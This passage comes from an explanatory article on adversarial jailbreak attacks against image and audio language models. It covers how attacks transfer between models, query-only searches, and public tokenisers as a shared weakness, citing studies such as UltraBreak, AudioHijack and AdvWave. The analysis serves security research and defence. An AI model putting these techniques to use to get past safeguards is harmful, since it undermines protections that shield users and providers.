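Transfer improved only when the models were near copies. In one test, the researchers built four models with the same encoder, language model and random starting values for the connecting network, then gave three of them extra training data. They scored the replies for how harmful and useful they were. The image scored about 87.5% on the model they had attacked and between 40% and 60% on the other three, up from about 15% without an attack. Training a model longer on the same data also weakened the attack. An image made on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, not far above the 30% of an ordinary image. But when Schaeffer and colleagues attacked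 eight close relatives of a target together, the image usually worked almost as well on the target as a direct attack would.

These models have no quantiser, so something else must cause the poor transfer. To credit tokens with blocking transferred images, researchers would have to show that transfer to token-based models is even worse, but transfer to these models is already almost zero, which leaves little room for a difference.

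Similarity also explains why AudioHijack did comparatively well on Voxtral Small. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a shared encoder was not enough, but the two Voxtral models also share a developer and a training method. The goals were also easier, because a short stock reply, such as a refusal, requires much less control over the model than a detailed answer to a harmful request.

### Transfer to closed models in 2026

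Jailbreak images still transferred poorly to closed models in the tests published in 2026. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces UltraBreak, a method meant to produce images that work across many requests and models. The researchers made the images on Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model, and tried them on two closed ones:

| Model | No attack | UltraBreak | Two older methods |
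|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% | 24% and 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 20% and 16% |

The UltraBreak image made almost no difference to GPT-5, and all three kinds of image made Claude Sonnet 4.5 comply less often. The rates are all even percentages, which suggests a test set of 50 requests, in which case UltraBreak's gain on GPT-5 was a single request. The paper attributes the failure to the size of the closed models, which are probably at least ten times larger than the model used to make the images. Both closed models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for their successors. Researchers are still looking for attacks that transfer better, as in *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026).

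Attacks transfer far better when they only disrupt a model. Zhang and colleagues altered recordings using only public speech encoders, and the attack transferred to Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The model's word error rate reached 81.3% on a set of Chinese recordings, and the average quality score of its answers to questions about audio fell from 7.81 to 5.89. Transfer varied widely between companies. On the same Chinese recordings, the word error rate was 60.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe, 19.2% for iFlytek's recogniser and only 6.3% for Doubao. Doubao might have a more robust encoder, or just one that differs more from those used in the attack.

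An outsider can therefore distort how some closed models interpret audio, but no one has shown that a transferred image or recording can control what these models output. This limit on the attacker's precision protects models with continuous features as much as models with discrete tokens.

### Attacks that only send queries

An attacker can also search by querying the target directly, without any gradient. The simplest method is random search, in which the attacker changes the input slightly, sends it, and keeps the change if the reply gets closer to the one they want. A more efficient version compares the effects of a random change and its opposite, as Yang and colleagues did to design the patterned ball that disrupted robots.

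A quantiser can hinder an attacker who relies on queries, even though the attack doesn't use the quantiser's derivative. In the toy model with one input and two tokens, the input starts at 0.20 and the token changes at 0.25. An attacker who tries 0.17 and 0.23 gets the same token both times and learns nothing. With 0.14 and 0.26, the tokens differ and the attacker learns which direction to move. The attacker therefore has to try changes large enough to flip some tokens, which is possible whenever the permitted change is larger than the margin. In real tokenisers, a tiny change flips many tokens at once, so it should be easy to find a change that has an effect, but it is harder to tell which of the flips helped.

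Commercial services usually pose the same problem for attackers, even without a tokeniser. An attacker who sees only the written reply will find that most small changes to an image leave a refusal unchanged, even in a model with continuous features. Zhao and colleagues, who developed Q-MLLM, argued that random search would struggle against their quantiser because jailbreaking is a complex goal. That is plausible, but random search would struggle against an ordinary model behind a commercial interface for the same reason.

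The attacker also needs many queries. A 15-second recording at 16,000 samples per second has 240,000 values. Measuring the effect of each value separately would take about 240,000 queries per step, while a white-box attacker gets the same information from one backward pass. Comparing random changes takes two queries per step, but each comparison gives very little information, so the search needs many more steps.

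Query limits therefore work against this kind of search, and a company can also look for accounts that send thousands of nearly identical files. Neither measure helps against an attack prepared on the attacker's own computers. AudioHijack ran its model there at least 8,000 times for each recording, where no company could see it. The finished file then reaches the service only once, through the account of an innocent user.

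Attacks that change the meaning of the input also need few queries. In these attacks, one model composes new text, images or speech for another and learns from the replies, rather than adjusting pixels or audio samples. Wang and colleagues' IDEATOR, which succeeded on 75% of harmful goals against Chameleon, made at most 21 attempts per goal and developed them on a different model. The query-only version of AdvWave got past GPT-4o's refusals in fewer than 30 queries. A query limit low enough to prevent these attacks would also interrupt ordinary conversations.

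Monitoring users' requests and the model's replies is more promising, because a harmful answer looks much the same however the attacker obtained it. A tokeniser can't help much against these attacks, since it preserves the content they rely on.

### Public tokenisers as a shared weakness

A company can keep its language model secret and still use a public tokeniser. The attacker then has full access to the encoder and the codebook, and can work out on their own computer which changes to an input will flip which tokens. Bhagwatkar and colleagues call their attacks on image tokenisers "application-agnostic" for this reason, and the attack on LLaVA-Med showed how much such changes can damage a model's answers.

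Speech models already share many components. *GLM-4-Voice* (2024) describes a publicly released speech tokeniser that its developers made by fine-tuning a speech recogniser. *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that combines GLM-4-Voice's tokens with continuous features from Whisper. *VITA-Audio* (2025) uses an encoder and decoder from CosyVoice, an open speech system, and *LongCat-Next* (2026) quantises the output of a Whisper encoder with eight codebooks. The attack by Zhang and colleagues, which garbled the output of closed recognisers, used Whisper's encoder and CosyVoice's tokeniser among its surrogates.

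Reuse is a problem for continuous encoders too, but tokens may make it worse. A developer who connects a continuous encoder to a language model can keep training the encoder, as Microsoft did with Phi-4-Multimodal, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that extra training weakens transferred attacks. Developers have a strong reason to leave a tokeniser unchanged, because the language model has learned what each token means. The copy inside a closed product is therefore likely to be identical to the public one. If so, an altered recording will produce exactly the tokens the attacker planned.

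A small update to the encoder might not stop an attack if the attacker has given each new token a margin, as Kang and colleagues did with AdvWave. In a continuous model, every small difference reaches the language model. No one appears to have published an experiment comparing the two designs in this way.

An attacker who knows the tokens still doesn't know how the hidden language model will respond to them. To get a particular reply, the attacker would still have to search by querying the model or find a similar open model. If the tokeniser is public, though, the attacker can search over tokens directly and build the recording afterwards without sending more queries. A developer could remove this advantage by training a private tokeniser, but would then have to train the language model to use it. The protection would last only as long as the weights stayed private.

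### What developers disclose

Developers of open models generally explain how their models read images and sound, as Mistral and Microsoft did, but much less is public about the leading closed models. Meng Chen, the lead author of the AudioHijack study, told IEEE Spectrum that proprietary models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are much harder to attack because little is known publicly about their architectures. Chen added that these models often contain open-source parts, such as pretrained audio encoders, and that the team was investigating whether it could attack the models through those parts. The article, published in May 2026, reported no results from that work.

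A price list or length limit in "image tokens" or "audio tokens" is no evidence that a model uses a quantiser. Companies also count continuous vectors as tokens, because each one fills a position in the language model's input, just as a text token does. In its report on Phi-4-Multimodal, for example, Microsoft states that a minute of audio takes up 750 tokens, but these are continuous vectors, each covering 80 milliseconds.

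Because of this, outsiders can't tell why GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted UltraBreak's images. Either model may or may not quantise images, and models that certainly don't were just as hard to attack by transfer. The developers have the weights, so they could find out by running an adaptive white-box attack, with a gradient estimate for any quantiser in the path. They could publish the success rate without releasing the model.
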